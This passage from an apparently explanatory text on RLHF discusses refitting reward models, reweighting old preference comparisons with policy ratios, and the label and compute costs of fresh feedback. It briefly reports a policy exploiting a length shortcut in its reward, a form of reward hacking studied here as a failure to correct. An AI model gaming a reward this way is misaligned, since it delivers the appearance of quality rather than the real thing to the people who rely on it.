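| Trained on demonstrations | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |

Refitting made a large difference only where the policy had learned the length shortcut. Without the length feature, the differences were well within the margin of error, and a frozen classifier did almost as well as the best refitted one. A developer who knows which feature a policy will exploit could leave it out. Refitting is more useful when nobody knows the feature in advance, as is usual with a neural reward model that has no list of named features.

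Wiliński and colleagues needed no new labels because the program already tracked which responses came from the policy. However, the reward measures resemblance to a fixed set of demonstrations, so the classifier may score a response lower for being different, even if it is better than any demonstration. People making new comparisons can recognize that such a response is better.

### Reweighting old comparisons

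Another way to avoid new labels is to make the old ones count differently. In their 2025 paper, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model partway through, giving each old comparison between responses A and B the weight

π(A) × π(B) / (π_ref(A) × π_ref(B))

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the model that wrote the responses. If the current policy is ten times as likely to write each response, the comparison counts 100 times. As with Swaminathan and Joachims's ratios for old logs, a few comparisons can get enormous weights. The researchers' limit on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. Keeping that limit constant when the largest weight rises tenfold takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons.

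On Reddit summaries, a gold reward model preferred the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's summaries to the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, the rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%.

But reweighting probably contributed little to this improvement. To keep the weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, so a comparison whose original weight was a million counted at most 1.4% more than one with a weight of 1. They also reset the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy each time they retrained the reward model. In a separate test with one seed, ordinary training scored 59.6%, resetting the reference without retraining the reward model scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Resetting the reference alone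 produced about two thirds of the largest gain.

Reweighting also cannot supply judgments that nobody made, such as verdicts on 400-word answers in the word-count example.

### The cost of fresh labels

A survey of the field, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), calls repeated refitting effective but expensive and slow.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations still collect preferences once and train the reward model on that fixed dataset.

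Anthropic's weekly rounds used 22,000 comparisons over five weeks, or about 4,400 a week, for helpfulness alone. Physical tasks can need far more data. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports two rounds of refitting on a single type of instruction, building a tower in a simulated world. The first round alone used 55,000 episodes of people interacting with the agent. The k-round formula does not account for the number of labels needed. If keeping α and β constant takes as many new labels in each round as in the first, ten rounds need ten times as many labels as one.

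Pooling also requires more computation, because each new reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far. Over ten equal rounds, the reward models process 55 rounds' worth of comparisons, compared with 10 if each used only the latest round. Continuous updating avoids this repeated training, but people then have to label comparisons while the policy trains. Asghari and colleagues used a simulated judge that could answer immediately. OpenAI found in 2019 that collecting labels from people during training left too little time to check their quality.
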